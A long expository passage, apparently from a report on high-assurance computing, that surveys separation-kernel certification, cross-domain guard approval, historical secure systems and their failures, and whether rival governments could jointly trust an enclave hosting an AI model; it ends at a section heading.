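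Mistakes of this kind are easy to miss because the program table is so much longer. Six partitions make only 30 ordered pairs to check, while 40 programs and 200 resources make 8,000. Levin and colleagues valued the partition table because a security officer can learn the system's basic policy from it, however complicated the program table becomes. They considered the original rule a viable default for vendors, since it never allows a flow that the final rule forbids.

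### What the profile required and what it assumed

The Information Assurance Directorate, the part of NSA responsible for protecting American systems, published the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* on 29 June 2007. A commercial laboratory had been evaluating the document since December 2006 to check whether its requirements were consistent, technically sound and justified by the threats. NIAP certified the profile on 17 July.

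The profile's target was EAL6 with several additions, among them a formal model of the security policy. It covers the kernel from the factory onward. NIAP's *Validation Report U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels* (2007) lists 15 threats, and five of them concern mistakes in installing, configuring or reconfiguring the kernel. The vendor therefore had to supply more than a kernel that keeps partitions apart:

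- cryptographic checks that nobody has altered the product during delivery;
- a tool that translates a configuration people can read into one the kernel can use;
- a start-up procedure that brings the kernel into a secure state;
- ways to detect failures, respond to them and recover securely;
- records of events that affect security.

The profile omits some features that buyers expect of an ordinary operating system. Nguyen and colleagues note that the profile has no requirements for identifying users or assigning duties to administrators, because a kernel inside a radio or an aircraft runs without anyone logging in.

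Two requirements made evaluation especially demanding. NSA itself had to analyse and attack every product, to show that the product could resist a highly capable attacker. The evaluation also had to cover the hardware. Under the profile's platform requirements, vendors had to define and specify the platform, and evaluators had to test its behaviour and security and look for vulnerabilities.

The profile's guarantees depend on several assumptions about how customers use the kernel. They must give the machine physical protection that suits the value of its data, and a trusted individual must write the configuration. The most important assumption for rivals is that, if the kernel has covert channels, every program running on it is trustworthy enough to outweigh the risk that it will use them to leak the data it can reach.

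A defence agency can meet that assumption by choosing which programs to run, but the two sides in a shared enclave can't, because each expects the other's code to be hostile. A certificate under this profile would therefore give them little protection against any covert channel left in the kernel. They would need a separate limit on leakage, backed by measurements on the actual machine.

NIAP's validators thought the profile was good for "particular types of high assurance applications" with rigorous definitions. They added that it was not intended for general-purpose operating systems, although such a system could run on top of a separation kernel.

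### One product, two certificates

In 2008 Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B became the first operating system certified against the profile. Its evidence included the mathematical model of the kernel's C code. A second certificate followed on 31 January 2011. According to Green Hills Software (2011), the newly certified version added support for ARINC 653 applications, a file system and basic networking. The company listed the F-22 and F-35 fighters, the B-2 bomber and the Boeing 787 among the aircraft that depended on INTEGRITY-178B.

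NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) covers only one version of the kernel on one model of circuit board with one type of PowerPC processor. An aircraft maker that used a different board could learn a lot from the evaluation, but it would not be using the certified product. The certificate also disclaims any warranty or government endorsement. A record in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, part of a database of public certification documents, gives the certificate's expiry date as 1 November 2014.

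Green Hills's announcement does not give the cost or length of the evaluation. Times are documented for the profile, which took about four years to write and about seven months to evaluate. The government and its contractors took roughly five years to get from the first planning meetings to the first certified kernel.

No other company completed the process. Wind River had a kernel under evaluation in 2009, but Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* still describes INTEGRITY-178 as the only operating system certified against the profile. This was a poor result for MILS, whose supporters had hoped that builders could choose among evaluated components from competing companies.

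### Why NSA withdrew the profile

The sec-certs entry for the profile, *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*, shows that the American scheme archived it on 1 September 2011, seven months after the second certificate. NSA attributed the decision to problems with assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity in applying the profile to "complex commodity platforms". It had experienced these problems first-hand while supporting the evaluations. It referred vendors to questions and answers, an email, and a March 2010 paper, *Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations*.

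The profile's requirements help explain why workstations caused trouble, because they make the hardware part of the evaluation and so each combination of parts is a new platform. The certified circuit board had one type of processor and a limited set of devices. An office workstation has several processor cores, firmware from different companies, and graphics and network cards that can read memory directly, and its manufacturer often changes the parts. A manufacturer that offers three processors, four main boards and five graphics cards has 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 platforms. Evaluators could reuse much of their work, but they would still have to determine what each change affected.

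Assurance maintenance means keeping the evidence valid as the product changes. If a vendor releases a security patch every month and a new evaluation takes a year, a version is 12 patches out of date by the time it receives its certificate. Customers must choose between a certified version with known flaws and a patched version without a certificate. The profile required vendors to have a plan for maintaining their rating, but having a plan doesn't shorten the evaluation.

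NSA's last reason, which would apply even to a kernel that never changed, was that conforming to the profile did not give enough confidence that the larger system around the kernel would protect national secrets. In the encryption device, for example, even a perfect kernel will deliver readable messages to the network if someone has mistakenly configured a channel from red to black.

NSA objected mainly to certifying kernels on their own. Aviation Today reports that the agency still supported investment in separation kernels and least privilege as "sound design choices for security-critical systems", and advised companies to keep consulting the profile when building a separation kernel. But it would stop supporting the certification of operating systems in general and concentrate on the evidence for whole systems in the environments where they run.

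### Was the old certificate still worth anything?

About nine years later, two competing vendors disagreed on this in Aviation Today. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, the German maker of the PikeOS separation kernel, argued that the profile and a high EAL are not enough to make a product secure. He said NIAP ended the profile partly because it considered any profile for EAL5 or higher inadequate, since security at those levels depends heavily on where the customer uses the product. He added that, to his company's knowledge, nobody had maintained the certificates since the withdrawal. Any flaws researchers had found since then would therefore remain in the certified versions.

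Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called that last point "technically correct" but irrelevant. He said that customers receive newer versions based on the certified code, with documents and evidence prepared to the same standard. He also pointed out that the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities had no entries for INTEGRITY-178.

Jastroch is right about what the certificate covers, but customers can still use the evidence behind it, as Jaenicke says. The empty CVE record is weaker evidence than Jaenicke suggests, because outsiders can rarely examine a closed product that runs mainly in aircraft and weapons. The updated evidence would be more persuasive if someone independent had checked it. Customers may have done so in their own projects, but a new buyer can't tell that from a certificate that expired in 2014.

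### European attempts at a successor

The European Union paid for EURO-MILS, a project that began in October 2012 and ran for 42 months. Its partners wanted to take PikeOS through a complete Common Criteria evaluation at the highest levels, with prototypes for cars and aircraft. The German and French security authorities sat on an advisory board. The partners wrote formal models of the kernel, tested it by trying to break in, and worked out how evaluators should treat mathematical evidence. But the evaluation was only partial, covering the security target and parts of the evidence on development, testing and vulnerabilities (EURO-MILS, 2016).

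Hardware was again a major obstacle. Some national schemes would certify a kernel on the assumption that the hardware worked correctly, while others wanted to evaluate the kernel and hardware together. EURO-MILS observed that a customer could easily buy a certified smart card but not a certified general-purpose processor. At the time, most products at EAL6 and EAL7 were smart cards, which have fixed hardware and a small program from a single supplier.

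EURO-MILS also blamed American policy, calling NSA's support for small secure operating systems "lacklustre" and INTEGRITY's EAL6 rating "disputed". SYSGO was a partner in the project, so this criticism came partly from a competitor. EURO-MILS dates the end of the American profile to 2010, probably because NSA circulated its reasons for ending the profile before the formal archiving in 2011.

The consortium wrote its own protection profile, with a minimum of EAL5 plus additions. The EURO-MILS profile of March 2016 was a finished proposal, but it lacked the official number it needed for registration. The space for the number contains only the words "registration ID".

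A second European project, certMILS, sought wider support for a new profile before finishing it. SYSGO describes a 2018 workshop in Trondheim that brought together kernel vendors, chip designers, laboratories and certification authorities. The draft profile had a common base and three optional modules for different ways of sharing processor time, so that a simple kernel wouldn't have to meet requirements written for a complicated one.

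*MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft*, by Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues, reports a survey about this draft. Only 12 people had completed the survey when it closed in December 2018. They generally agreed that separation kernels needed a profile, but they wanted assurance levels ranging from EAL3 to EAL7. One respondent complained that the questions were leading. The survey is weak evidence of opinion across the industry because so few people replied, but the technical comments are useful.

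Several of the comments concern hardware that a kernel can't fully control. One comment warned that a device with direct memory access can bypass the kernel's protection unless the hardware restricts the device too. Others asked how the profile would treat Spectre and leaks through shared caches. Another pointed out that many processors run some software at a higher privilege than the kernel, and the kernel has to trust that software but can't inspect it. The same kinds of complexity make a workstation hard to evaluate, and a server for a large AI model has all of them.

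Companies meanwhile continued to have kernels certified against their own security targets. In 2018 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified PikeOS 4.2.2 at EAL3 with an added requirement for fixing flaws, according to sec-certs. That was at least two levels below EURO-MILS's target. The testing company atsec lists a later PikeOS version under September 2023 in its *common criteria certificates*. According to the same list, in 2024 BSI certified PR/SM, the software that divides IBM mainframes into partitions, at EAL5 with additions. PR/SM runs only on IBM's own machines, which avoids much of the difficulty with interchangeable hardware.

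The L4Re separation kernel received a German certificate on 18 February 2025, which sec-certs lists as expiring on 18 February 2030. When it was issued, the countries in the Common Criteria arrangement had already adopted a five-year limit on certificates, but the limit does not address patches released during those five years.

NIAP still certifies commercial products. Rolf (2025), in *US NIAP Overview*, counted more than 250 products in over 1,000 configurations. American certificates now usually report conformance to a specific profile rather than the EAL they once gave. The February 2025 record for Oracle Linux, for instance, lists a profile for operating systems and two packages of requirements for secure connections. That September, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) published a management advisory after asking the directors of NIAP and NSA's cybersecurity branch to comment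 on its recommendations.

### How a guard gets approved

Guards come under a different American regime, which treats the product as one part of an installation. NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office runs this regime, writes the Raise the Bar requirements and oversees the testing. The office took over from an earlier body in 2017, and a 2022 presidential memorandum clarified its authority over systems that handle national security information. NSA says the office also collects and distributes intelligence on threats to cross-domain solutions, so testers can learn from attacks on equipment already in use.

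Suppose the planning office wants to connect its Secret and unclassified networks. Adam divides the approval process into four phases:

1. Definition: the planners confirm that they need a connection. With the help of their agency's cross-domain support office, they decide whether to buy a guard, modify one or build one.
2. Verification: engineers document the design, the configuration and the rules for data. If the guard is new or has changed, a laboratory tests it.
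3. Validation: officials assess the expected risk, engineers install the guard, and testers examine it on site. The officials then assess the risk again for the guard as installed.
4. Post-accreditation: inspectors visit the site, administrators install patches, and the guard goes through accreditation again every year.

Before the planners can deploy a guard, it must appear on the office's baseline, a list of approved products. Some of the most secret networks may use a different approval process. Buying a listed guard is usually quickest and cheapest, and the planners may need only new rules for their fuel orders. Adam estimates that building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. He doesn't say how much of that time and money goes to testing.

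The amount of testing depends on what has changed:

| Assessment | What the testers examine |
|---|---|
| Full laboratory assessment | Every feature, even those the customer doesn't plan to use, with most attention to new or changed ones |
| Delta assessment | Every change since the previous test |
| Regression assessment | Repairs to faults that a full or delta assessment found |
| Ruleset testing | The rules that the guard applies to data |
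| Site-based assessment | The guard where it operates, or at the depot that configures it |

Suppose the full assessment finds that the guard accepts an order with a fifth field. The maker repairs the parser, and a regression assessment examines the repair. If the maker later adds support for photographs, a delta assessment covers that change without repeating the full assessment. This makes frequent updates affordable, but testers must correctly identify everything a change affects. A new image library might also alter how the guard uses memory for fuel orders, and testers who concentrated on photographs could miss the effect.

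The requirements also change, because NSA revises Raise the Bar every year to account for new threats and newly discovered flaws. A guard that passed its first assessment may therefore need new work even if it hasn't changed. Adam warns agencies that they must patch, monitor and improve a guard until they take it out of service. Where possible, officials want agencies to replace local guards with shared services run by specialist providers, which would reduce the long-term cost of this work.

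Separation kernels are still used under this regime. Green Hills reports that its newer kernel, INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, is the operating system in a Collins Aerospace combat training system that appears on the American baseline. Aviation Today reports that the system can run four encryption channels at once, from unclassified to Top Secret. The kernel no longer needs its own certificate against a national profile. Evidence about the kernel instead supports the case for one particular system, whose testers can also see how Collins configured the kernel.

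### What a certificate shows, and what repeated testing shows

The two regimes leave different gaps:

| | Kernel certificate | Guard approval |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators examine | One version on specified hardware | A listed product and its installation |
| Main evidence | Design, source code, mathematical model and attacks | Tests and attacks against current requirements |
| After a change | The certificate no longer covers the result | Testers examine the change |
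| Customer's configuration | Outside the evaluation | Part of the assessment |
| Main weakness | Becomes outdated | Can miss flaws that no test triggers |

A certificate like INTEGRITY-178B's can support a strong claim about a small program. If the model matches the code and the assumptions hold, the separation result covers every input, including ones no tester would think of. It doesn't cover a later version, another processor, a badly written configuration or a kind of attack unknown at the time of the evaluation.

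Site tests can find a forgotten cable, a dangerous rule or a missing patch. But they examine only a tiny share of the messages that an attacker could send. Suppose a filter wrongly passes one malicious file in a million, and a laboratory tries 10,000 malicious files at random. The chance that the tests reveal the flaw is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 percent. Skilled testers do better than this because they look for likely weak points, though a skilled attacker will look for them too.

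Outsiders also find it hard to judge a guard's approval. NSA distributes the detailed Raise the Bar documents through a restricted government network, and the results of individual tests are seldom public. An American official can ask what the testers tried and which risks they accepted, but a foreign government would mostly have to take the listing on trust. The kernel profile, by contrast, was public, so anyone could at least read what a certified product had to do and notice the assumption about covert channels.

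Rivals sharing an enclave would need elements of both certification regimes. The kernel and the guard's central checks should be small and change rarely, so that both sides can examine them as thoroughly as they would an EAL6 product. The model-serving software and hardware drivers are far too large for that and change much more often. Each new version of them would need tests on the actual machine and a review of whether the change could affect the parts both sides had already examined.

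Attestation would help the two governments track what they had approved, because even a one-line patch changes the code's fingerprint. It would also make the maintenance problem obvious. If the owner updates the serving software every week and the evaluator needs a month to examine each version, the enclave will always run software at least four updates old. If one of those updates repairs a serious flaw, the governments must either stop the evaluation for a month or run code that one of them hasn't finished checking.

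## Where have these systems failed?

Few people outside government know how often attackers have defeated a cross-domain guard. An agency that loses secrets this way has good reason not to disclose it, because the details would help other attackers. Even ordinary test results are hard to obtain, as Daughety and colleagues complained. Adam describes guards as high-value targets and lists threats from suppliers, insiders and people with access to the building, but he gives no examples of actual attacks.

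The public record is therefore a biased sample. It overrepresents leaks that reached the newspapers, flaws in products that civilians also use, and projects whose engineers were free to write about them. It would probably not include a spy who quietly extracted data through a cross-domain guard.

Aesec quotes Schell's claim that at least half a dozen systems built on security kernels ran for years against hostile states "without a single reported security patch". The kernels may have been that secure, but few outsiders could examine them, and a spy who broke one would not have reported the flaw. We can therefore learn from public cases how these systems fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often they do.

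### Secure systems that few people used

Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s building a security kernel for its popular VAX computers. Karger, Zurko and colleagues write in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that they aimed for class A1, the highest in the Orange Book, while letting customers keep their software. The kernel ran several simulated VAX computers on one real machine and controlled what they could share. Each could run Digital's standard VMS or ULTRIX-32 operating system with its usual applications.

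Simulation slows an operating system because the kernel must intervene whenever the system uses a privileged instruction. The original VAX design did not let the kernel intercept some of these instructions, so Digital changed the microcode. VMS also used all four of the VAX's privilege levels, but the kernel needed the highest. The engineers made VMS's top two levels share one, which weakened protection inside each simulated machine but not between machines. They developed much of the kernel in simulated machines running on the kernel itself, so it was at least fast enough for daily programming.

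Timing leaks were harder to prevent. On a VAX with several processors, programs could signal to each other through the shared memory bus. The kernel couldn't give each program its own bus, so it made their clocks inaccurate. Wei-Ming Hu, one of the engineers, called this "fuzzy time". The kernel updated the clock at random intervals. It also delayed notices that a disk had finished its work, because a program could use a steady stream of them as a clock.

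Suppose the sender can change the length of an operation by 0.1 milliseconds, while the blurred clock adds a random error of about 5 milliseconds to each measurement. Averaging n measurements divides the error by √n, so the receiver needs about

(5 / 0.1)² = 2,500

measurements before the error is as small as the signal. At 10 milliseconds each, that takes 25 seconds for one rather unreliable bit. Honest programs also suffer, because they can't measure short times accurately either.

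Digital had begun trials with outside customers when it cancelled the kernel in 1990. Its builders blamed the market, not a flaw in the design. Few customers were ready to buy it, and American export controls limited sales abroad. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) describes how the American government had moved from paying for secure systems to evaluating commercial ones. Manufacturers therefore had to recover their costs from sales. Aesec quotes Schell's estimate that a high-assurance security kernel takes 10 to 15 years and tens of millions of dollars to build and evaluate. A company that spent $50 million and found 500 buyers would have to recover $100,000 from each.

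The project still offered lessons on access control, layering, keeping the kernel small and checking its assurance, which Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) describe in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*.

Secure Computing Corporation built LOCK to exceed the A1 requirements and, according to Cryptosmith's *LOCK*, deployed a couple of dozen systems in military command centres. LOCK could grant access based on which program was running as well as who was running it, and the company reused this technique in its Sidewinder firewall.

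NSA took the opposite approach with NetTop, a workstation that let one person use several networks at once. In 1999 the agency's advisory board, alarmed by the shift to commercial workstations, gave the researchers a year to find a remedy. Meushaw and Simard describe what followed in *NetTop Eight Years Later*. They helped invent NetTop, so they are not neutral, but they are frank about its troubles.

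The researchers combined two existing products, VMware's software and NSA's own SELinux. VMware's software ran several copies of Windows on one PC, each attached to a different network. SELinux ran underneath it and hosted no other application. The researchers demonstrated a prototype in July 2000. Seven NSA analysts then spent ten weeks writing hostile programs inside one virtual machine. They could crash that machine, but not the other virtual machines or the host system.

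In 2001, fifteen trainee specialists attacked NetTop over a network for twelve weeks. The configuration was so restrictive that they had to ask the researchers to loosen it before they could begin. They found weaknesses to fix but no fatal flaw, though Anderson's panel had warned that a failed attack proves little. The trainees accepted NetTop for separating Top Secret from Secret but had reservations about recommending it for unclassified networks.

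NSA managers met on 10 September 2001 to decide whether to proceed but reached no decision. After the next day's attacks, US Central Command in Florida had to work with many allies' networks and had no room for all the computers this required. The researchers built a version that could reach six networks from one desk. Users liked it, but the people who maintained it did not, partly because NSA offered no round-the-clock support at first. Once, when a copy of Windows crashed, an experienced operator pressed the reset button, which restarted every virtual machine on the workstation.

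NetTop took longer to approve than to develop. NSA's director of information assurance approved it more than three and a half years into the project, and only for separating Top Secret and Secret networks. The intelligence agencies then required another accreditation, under rules that were not written with one computer running several operating systems in mind. NSA itself was not a strong customer, because it had outsourced its office computing and NetTop did not fit the contract.

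By 2008 government staff were using several thousand NetTops. Meushaw and Simard had hoped that a large commercial market would make the product cheap, but the two companies that licensed it sold mainly to defence and intelligence customers. The companies earned most of their money from services and had little reason to lower the price.

NetTop's isolation was much weaker than A1, but Meushaw and Simard argue that it was better than the commercial alternatives officials were adopting. If they are right, each year of delay left officials with weaker isolation than NetTop offered. The American separation-kernel profile produced only one certified product, which suggests that the problem was not unique to NetTop.

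### Flaws outside the kernel

Programs around a kernel can fail even when the kernel works. In July 2019 the security company Armis disclosed eleven flaws, which it called URGENT/11, in IPnet, a network stack (the software that handles a device's network connections). Six of them could let an attacker run code on a device by sending it network traffic, without a password or any action by a user.

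Several of the flaws involved a little-used feature of TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. A sender can mark some data as urgent and include a number that shows where the urgent data ends. In one case, an attacker sets this number to zero. IPnet subtracts one while calculating how much data to copy, but the variable can't hold a negative number, so the result becomes

2³² − 1 = 4,294,967,295.

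The copy no longer has its intended limit, so the attacker's data can run past the memory reserved for it and overwrite memory that controls what the program does next.

Wind River bought IPnet's developer in 2006 and shipped the stack with VxWorks, its general-purpose real-time operating system. The safety-certified editions were not affected. The US government's advisory also listed the older 2.x versions of VxWorks 653, the partitioning kernel for aircraft, as unaffected, and the newer 3.x versions as possibly affected. The developer had licensed IPnet to other companies before the sale, so in October 2019 American agencies added more systems to the warning, including Green Hills's INTEGRITY. That entry covers the INTEGRITY product family and an optional network stack, so it doesn't show that the certified INTEGRITY-178B contained the flaw.

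None of the eleven flaws was in code that keeps partitions apart. The damage depended on where the builders had put the network stack, so a better kernel helps only if they use it to isolate the stack. In ordinary VxWorks, the stack runs with the kernel's privileges, and an attacker who takes it over controls the device. If the stack has its own partition, as in a careful MILS design, the attacker can read or change any unencrypted traffic and misuse every channel the configuration gives it, but can't read other partitions' memory.

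Public reports of flaws in guards are rare, but a few concern closely related products. In 2014 a US government advisory described a flaw in the proxy server that Fox-IT sold with its data diode. A malicious web page could make a logged-in administrator's browser send commands to the server. The diode still carried data in only one direction, but an attacker might have been able to change how the proxy server behaved.

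A more serious flaw affected genugate, a high-security German firewall. In 2021 the Austrian company SEC Consult reported that one of its login methods could accept any credentials, so anyone who could reach the administration page could log in as any user, including the one with full control. A careful site reduces this danger by confining the page to a separate network. In both cases the weak point was the software for managing the device, which must be able to change the rules the rest of the device enforces.

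### Three acceptable systems, one unacceptable chain

Secrets can also leak through a chain of systems that are each secure enough for their own users. This is the cascade problem, which the National Computer Security Center described in its 1987 guide to applying the Orange Book to networks.

The Center's guidance of 1985 gave a simple way to decide how strong a system must be. It assigned a number to the most secret data on the system and another to the clearance of its least-cleared user:

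risk index = data sensitivity − user clearance.

An index of 1 called for class B1, 2 for B2, 3 for B3 and 4 for A1. The guidance considered an index of 5 or more beyond the technology of the day. Suppose three offices connect their systems:

| System | Most secret data | Least-cleared users | Risk index | Class needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Top Secret (5) | Secret (3) | 2 | B2 |
| Logistics | Secret (3) | Confidential (2) | 1 | B1 |
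| Supply | Confidential (2) | Uncleared (0) | 2 | B2 |
| All three together | Top Secret (5) | Uncleared (0) | 5 | Stronger than A1 |

Each office buys a system of the required class. Planning and logistics exchange only Secret files, and logistics and supply exchange only Confidential ones. Each link joins two systems at the same level, so neither link appears to need a guard.

An attacker who wants a Top Secret plan could get it in this way:

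1. A Trojan horse defeats the planning system and copies the plan into a file labelled Secret.
2. The link carries the file to logistics, as the rules allow.
3. A second Trojan horse defeats the logistics system and relabels the file Confidential.
4. The next link carries it to supply, where a third Trojan horse relabels it Unclassified and an uncleared user opens it.

The attacker must defeat three systems, which may sound reassuring. Suppose the chance of defeating each B2 system is 10 percent, and the chance for the B1 system is 30 percent. If the three results are independent, the chance of defeating them all is

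0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003,

or 0.3 percent. But attackers who can defeat one B2 system can probably defeat another, especially if both run the same software. In the worst case, anyone who can break one of the B2 systems can break all three, and the chance is 10 percent.

The offices could remove one link or replace it with a diode that carries files only towards the more secret system. They could also put a guard on the link, but the Trojan horse's file already has the right label, so the guard would have to examine its contents. Finding the cheapest set of changes is difficult in a large network. Horton and colleagues showed in 1993 that it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method.

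An official who approves only one system can easily miss such a chain. Meushaw and Simard report that American accreditors rarely approved new security equipment without consulting colleagues, because one agency's decision could create risks for others. That was one reason NetTop took so long to gain acceptance. Aesec argues that the only proven methods of combining secure components need a reference monitor that covers the whole system. Aesec sells such a monitor, but the example supports its point that approving each component separately isn't enough.

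### Weak guards between distant levels

David Bell, LaPadula's co-author, argued in 2005, and again in 2006, that agencies were using guards with too little assurance to connect networks at widely different classification levels. Evaluators had methods for building and checking much stronger systems, but agencies had largely stopped asking for such systems.

A guard between a Secret network and uncleared users has a risk index of 3, which called for class B3. Many guards of Bell's time ran on operating systems certified at about EAL4. Comparisons of the two scales usually put EAL4 near B1 and EAL6 near B3, so a Secret-to-uncleared guard on one of these systems was about two classes too weak. The comparison is rough because the Common Criteria let vendors choose which functions to have evaluated.

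NSA does not appear to have answered Bell publicly, but two of its staff, Meushaw and Simard, confirmed part of his premise in 2008 while defending NetTop. They pointed out that SELinux had reached EAL4 with additions, the same level as most of the operating systems beneath approved cross-domain solutions. They meant that NetTop was no worse than the equipment already in use, but that equipment was what Bell objected to. Aesec adds that the evaluations SELinux had passed did not address deliberate subversion, which Karger and Schell considered the greatest danger.

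Officials could reply that a certificate is only part of the protection. NSA also limited NetTop to adjacent classification levels and intended it for places where every user was cleared for the most secret network. These users have less reason to attack the machine from the keyboard, but their clearance does not stop malicious software that arrives over the network.

A stronger reply is that without a guard, users will probably carry files by hand. This justifies a modest guard as a temporary measure. But the guard also gives a remote attacker a permanent path to try, while a memory stick needs someone to carry it. NSA's later Raise the Bar requirements partly follow Bell's conclusion, though they rely more on redundant filters and repeated tests than on proofs.

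### Discs, flash drives and hidden text

The best-known leak from SIPRNet, the American military's Secret network, needed no technical attack. In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and about 250,000 diplomatic cables from the network. Manning later told a court-martial that she had put files on discs at work, moved them to her own computer and sent them to WikiLeaks over the internet.

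Manning had the necessary clearance, and her workstation had a working disc writer. A kernel that enforced "no write down" could have refused to write Secret files to an unclassified drive. But if the administrators had labelled the drive Secret, the kernel would have allowed the copy, and only rules and guards at the door would have kept the disc in the building.

A disc also carries far more than most covert channels. An ordinary CD holds about 700 megabytes. At 100 bits a second, the rate that the Orange Book called high, sending that much would take

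700,000,000 × 8 / 100 = 56,000,000 seconds,

or about 21 months. A disc writer needs only a few minutes.

Removable media can also bring attacks in. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had infected American military networks in 2008 through a flash drive plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. The malware spread on classified and unclassified systems. After the 2010 leak, the Defense Department disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet computers, but about 12 percent kept the ability because staff needed it for their work.

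People are less tempted to bypass a barrier if they have a convenient way through it. Some NSA analysts handled files that might contain malicious code, and the rules required them to carry these files to a separate computer. The transfers were awkward, and cleaning an infected machine took so long that the analysts could hardly do their jobs. Meushaw and Simard's colleagues gave them BoxTop, a version of NetTop with a one-way path into a sealed virtual machine. The analysts could examine a file there, print what they needed through a special mechanism, and then restore the machine to a clean state with the press of a button.

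Someone can also approve a document without knowing everything it contains. In March 2005 American soldiers at a checkpoint in Baghdad killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who was escorting a freed hostage. At the end of April, American forces published their report on the shooting as a PDF with black boxes over the classified passages. Within a day or so, readers found they could copy the text beneath the boxes into another program. The hidden text included soldiers' names and details of checkpoint procedures.

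A PDF lists instructions for drawing each page. The report's PDF drew the words and then drew black rectangles over them, so the file still contained every word. A guard that extracts text and rebuilds the document might have copied the hidden passages along with the visible ones. Converting each page to an image would have removed the hidden passages, because an image records only the visible colours, but readers could then no longer have searched the text. In December 2005 the NSA published instructions for removing classified text before making a PDF.

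| Case | Faulty layer | Would a better kernel have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| VAX security kernel, cancelled in 1990 | Market and cost | No; customers did not buy the strong kernel on offer |
| NetTop's slow adoption, 1999–2008 | Approval, support and sales | Perhaps with approval for more distant levels, but not with the other delays |
| URGENT/11, 2019 | Network stack | Only if the builders had used it to isolate the stack |
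| Fox-IT's diode proxy, 2014, and genugate, 2021 | Administration software | No, because an administrator's commands are legitimate to the kernel |
| Cascade problem, described in 1987 | Connections between systems | Partly; it would make each step harder, but the chain would remain |
| Weakly assured guards, criticised in 2005 and 2006 | Guard and its operating system | Yes, though the guard's filters would also need to be strong |
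| SIPRNet documents copied to discs, 2010 | User and removable media | Only if its configuration had blocked the disc writer |
| Calipari report, 2005 | Document preparation and review | No |

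## Who could vouch for the system when the two sides are rivals?

Every approval described so far depended on an official with the authority to accept the risk. Two rivals sharing an enclave have no such official in common, so each government has to decide for itself whether to trust equipment that the other may have supplied. Allies, telecommunications regulators and nuclear inspectors have all dealt with parts of this problem, but only the inspectors tried to build a single device that two hostile states would both trust.

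### One government or one alliance

Under the official American definition, which Adam quotes, a single authority administers each security domain. A guard joins two domains and therefore two authorities, but American policy puts one body above both. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) gives the final decision on each connection to a departmental committee, which weighs the need for the connection against the risk to every affected system and to the department as a whole. The guard must sit in the "controlling domain", so one side's administrators run it.

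A hierarchy like this can settle disputes quickly. If a unit urgently needs a connection, the chair of a lower panel can grant interim approval within 24 to 48 hours, unless someone objects. If a guard is running outside its approved configuration, the chain of command decides whether to disconnect it. Rival states would have no common authority to appeal to when such procedures failed.

The policy also covers links to foreign partners. Officials may release a guard, or information about one, to another government only if the release satisfies American disclosure and export rules. Guards built for Foreign Military Sales, the programme through which Washington sells arms to other governments, must also meet the Raise the Bar requirements. An ally that buys one accepts NSA's judgement, but a rival would probably consider NSA's involvement a reason not to connect it.

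American agencies accept one another's evidence. Under the Department of Defense's rules on reciprocity, an agency that wants a guard already in use elsewhere receives the security plan, the test procedures and the results. It repeats only the tests its own site requires. This saves a lot of work, but relies on the first agency having tested honestly.

NATO applies the same approach to 32 governments. Its information exchange gateways connect NATO networks with those of member states, military missions and outside organisations. Each gateway consists of servers that relay mail and other traffic, plus the guards and firewalls that protect them. One type links the NATO Secret network to the network of a NATO-led mission, which may include troops from non-member countries. All members have accepted common classification levels and minimum security rules, and an accreditation authority must approve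 each connection.

NATO's rules also include a principle better suited to rivals, called the self-protecting node. Each network's operator must treat every connected network as untrusted and protect its own. A member state can keep its own guard on its own premises and need not rely on NATO's guard to protect national secrets.

Two rivals that wanted only to exchange files could each build a guard at home and let a message cross only if both guards passed it. This doesn't work inside an enclave, because both sides' programs run on the same processor and kernel, so at least one government has to rely on a chip it did not make.

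### What a certificate is worth abroad

Governments can also rely on each other's product evaluations. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which members revised in 2014, a laboratory in one member country evaluates a product and the other members accept the certificate without repeating the work. The members that issue certificates periodically assess one another's schemes to check that their laboratories work to the same standard.

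In August 2026 the Common Criteria portal listed 36 members, half of which issue certificates while the rest only accept them. China and Russia are not members. The latest to join, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, were Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus in the summer of 2025. Britain still accepts other members' certificates but stopped issuing its own in 2019, saying that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security than good design and a quick response to threats.

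Recognition under the arrangement normally stops at EAL2, the second-lowest of seven levels. It can extend to requirements from EAL4 if the product meets a collaborative protection profile, which is written by an international group of governments, vendors and laboratories. The existing profiles cover products such as network devices, disk encryption and databases. The separation kernels with European certificates have no such profile, so other members need to recognise their evaluations only up to EAL2 and can ignore any deeper examination of the design and source code, which is the evidence a distrustful government would most want.

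The other limit is that a member may decline to recognise another member's certificate for a product it wants to use to protect classified information. Two states sharing an enclave would almost certainly classify the weights and tests, so either could reject the other's certificate without breaking the arrangement. The arrangement is not legally binding in any case.

These limits help explain how rivals can both belong to it. Pakistan accepts certificates issued by India, and Greece accepts those issued by Turkey. Pakistan's membership shows that a government can agree to recognise a rival's evaluations of ordinary commercial products, but it is very little evidence that Pakistan would trust an Indian laboratory with a product that guards its military secrets.

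The Common Criteria standard is available to anyone, because the International Organization for Standardization publishes it as ISO/IEC 15408. CCUF, a forum for Common Criteria users, gives China as an example of a country outside the recognition arrangement that may use the ISO version. Two rivals could therefore write a protection profile for their enclave in terms that both sides' engineers already know, but each side would still need to do its own evaluation.

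### Britain's examination of Huawei's code

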